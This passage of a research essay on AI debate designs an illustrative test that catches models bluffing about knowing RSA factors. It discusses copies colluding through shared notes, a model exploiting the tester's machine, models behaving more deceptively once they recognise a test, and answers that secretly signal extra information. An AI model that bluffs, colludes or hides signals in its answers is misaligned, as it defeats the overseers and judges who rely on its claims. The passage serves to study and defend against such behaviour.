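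### An illustrative experiment

The following design is an illustration, and nobody has run it. The tester makes 100 numbers N, each from two new 1,024-bit primes, and for each of three groups runs the model once on every number.

| Group | What the model has | Whose factors it can give |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | A note with the factors of N | N only |
| Uninformed | The same kind of note about an unrelated number | Neither N nor the planted numbers |
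| Equipped | The uninformed group's note, and a tool that looks up factors in the tester's records | N and the planted numbers |

The equipped group stands in for a model with a general ability to factor, because no model is known to have one at this size. Each run then has four steps:

1. The tester asks the model, as a debater who has to convince a judge, whether the smaller prime factor of N lies in a certain range. A coin toss has decided whether it does. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
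2. A fresh copy, with the same note and tools but no debate, answers the same question.
3. Twenty more fresh copies each answer one question about a different planted number.
4. The tester asks the original debater for the smaller prime factor of N, and tries the division.

This makes 6,600 answers in all, plus 300 requests for a factor. Every question states the same 75% confidence threshold.

The tester should ask about only one range for each number. If the tester asked about several, all those containing the prime would overlap, and a model without the factors could guess where the prime was by finding where most of the ranges overlap.

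A run passes if at least 19 of its 20 planted answers are right, and fails if two or more are wrong. Any other run has too many don't-know answers for a verdict. A model that always guesses almost never passes. A model that is right 99% of the time nearly always passes, so there is about a 99% chance that at least 95 of the 100 equipped runs will pass. Even occasional bluffing is risky. If a bluffer's copies guess on half the planted questions and abstain on the rest, 98% of its runs fail. If they guess on a quarter, 73% fail, and if they guess on a tenth, 26% fail.

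The tester should check two things before looking at the verdicts. The informed group should answer at least 95 of the 100 questions about N correctly, since otherwise the model probably can't compare 308-digit numbers reliably. If the uninformed group gives 100 definite answers about N, it should get between 40 and 60 right, and a higher score would suggest that the answers are leaking.

| Result | What it would mean |
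|---|---|
| At least 95 equipped runs pass and at least 95 uninformed runs fail | The test can tell ability from bluffing in this model |
| Uninformed debaters make definite claims about N, but most of their runs get no verdict | The copies abstain, so the test misses the bluff |
| Several uninformed runs pass | Something reveals the planted answers |
| Informed runs fail | The test rejects true claims by a model that knows one fact and has no general ability |

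The last result is likely if the copies guess, because the factors of N don't help with any other number. The fourth step tests whether a direct request would have worked better. The informed model should be able to copy out a factor, which would settle its claim about N without any planted questions.

A tester could also repeat the informed runs with an instruction to deny knowing the factors, and then try to extract them as Cywiński and colleagues did. But the model would be concealing the factors because a prompt told it to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their benchmark, which depends on current models imitating dishonesty fairly well when asked.

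### Copies that share habits or notes

All the fresh copies come from the same model, so they share its habits. The coin toss behind each planted answer stops a bluffer from gaining much from these shared habits, but they still weaken the evidence from abstention. Twenty don't-know answers may all come from one trained habit and give the judge little more evidence than one would. The tester can detect this if nearly every run has either no abstentions or twenty.

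Bob and the judge can also share habits. A reader of the post by Elasky and colleagues pointed out that their debaters and judges always came from the same model family, so a critic might miss the same errors as the judge. The researchers thought this was likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

Shared notes are a more serious problem. In their theory of proofs with two provers, Hammond and Adam-Day let the provers agree on a strategy in advance, but not communicate while the checker questions them. A memory feature or a shared folder would break this rule. One way to detect such sharing is to put a different random word in each original run and ask the copies for the word. In the illustrative experiment, a leak from the informed runs to the uninformed ones would also show up as more than 60 correct answers about N.

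### Calculators and code

A calculator doesn't help much with factoring a 617-digit number, and the informed group may need one to compare the prime with the limits of the range. A tool that runs code is riskier because the model might find the tester's list of primes on the same machine or exploit a mistake in how the tester generated them.

The tester can vary the length of the planted numbers to distinguish real computation from a leak. A laptop can factor a 60-digit number in seconds, so a model that computes the factors will do well at that length and fall to chance at 617 digits. If its accuracy stays high as the numbers grow, it is probably getting the answers from somewhere else. Running the same questions with the tool switched off and reading the log of commands should help find the source.

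Cywiński and colleagues had a similar problem with the hidden instruction, because the model could already decode some Base64 before they trained it. They found this by also applying their techniques to the untrained model. They chose an auditor that couldn't decode Base64, so that it couldn't read the answer directly.

### Recognising the test

Language models are fairly good at telling a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models scored 0.83 on it, meaning it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. For transcripts of models acting as agents, the score was 0.95.

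Asking a model what it thinks is more informative than waiting for it to mention a test. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models without a reasoning stage mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) also found that what models represent internally about being tested can differ from what they say about it. In the Olmo models, whose intermediate versions are public, awareness of being tested was already present before fine-tuning, and the first stage of fine-tuning strengthened it.

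A model's behaviour once it recognises a test is harder to predict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which mention a test often behave more safely, and that adding or removing such remarks in a model's reasoning changes how often it takes covert actions. But it also cites experiments in which artificially raising or lowering this awareness had opposite effects in different models. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who found that models, especially larger ones, were more deceptive when prompts looked like a benchmark.

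If a copy becomes more cautious, it will abstain, and the secret-factor test will miss the bluff. If it becomes more deceptive, it will guess more often and fail, and the test will seem to work better than it would in real use.

A question about the factors of a 617-digit number will always look like a test. That doesn't affect the comparison between N and the planted numbers, provided the model treats both as tests, but it matters a great deal if the tester wants to predict how the model will behave in an ordinary dispute. As a partial check, the tester could present half the planted questions as part of a routine security audit and compare the abstention rates of the two halves. With 1,000 questions in each half, a difference of more than about four percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

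Researchers can also train a model to reveal when it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only during evaluations. The hints can show that the model has recognised a test even when its output doesn't mention one.

### Leaks through the transcript

The transcript of a secret-factor test can give away the factors. Each truthful yes-or-no answer about where p lies reveals up to one binary digit of p. The prime factors of RSA-2048 are about 1,024 binary digits long, but Don Coppersmith proved in a 1996 paper that the first half of either factor's digits is enough to factor the number, so about 512 well-chosen answers could reveal the secret. A model later trained on those transcripts may answer questions about N correctly without being able to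 factor. A higher score on numbers from earlier tests than on new ones would be a sign of this.

A transcript can also carry information about something other than the question asked. Holland and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a long list for any marked item. If one half of the list contains three times as many marked items as the other, a random search returns an item from that half 75% of the time, so a correct answer is also evidence of which half has more. Similarly, a model asked to name "a factor of N" can choose between p and q to signal a "yes" or a "no" on another matter. Asking for the smaller factor, as in the illustrative experiment, removes that choice.

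The small shifts in reported probabilities that Holland and colleagues studied add up over a long debate. In the most favourable case they consider, a shift Δ below 1/2,400 barely affects the debater's chance of winning. The information conveyed grows in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, so at that size it would take about six million rounds to convey most of one yes-or-no fact. This particular method would therefore convey very little in a test with twenty short answers.

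They suggest letting the opponent challenge a persistent drift over many rounds as well as an error in a single round. Averaging over 10,000 rounds can reveal a shift a hundred times smaller than one round can, but the judge then has to check all those rounds.

For factors, Tompa and Woll's proof avoids leaks altogether, because the judge can check it by ordinary computation. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that leaks can't always be avoided when the check depends on an outside source such as a laboratory or a doctor. Suppose a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes every test. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random, invent perfect results for it and behave exactly like an honest one. To catch it, the judge has to ask the laboratory about that molecule, which means learning what the molecule is.

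A debate doesn't remove the problem. If both debaters know the molecule, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the honest one knows it, Chiesa and colleagues show that the secret still can't be protected in some cases, even when everyone follows the rules. In their solution, the laboratory digitally signs its results, so the company can prove that it holds genuine results for some molecule without revealing which one. The laboratory still sees the molecule, and the judge has to trust the laboratory to sign only real results.
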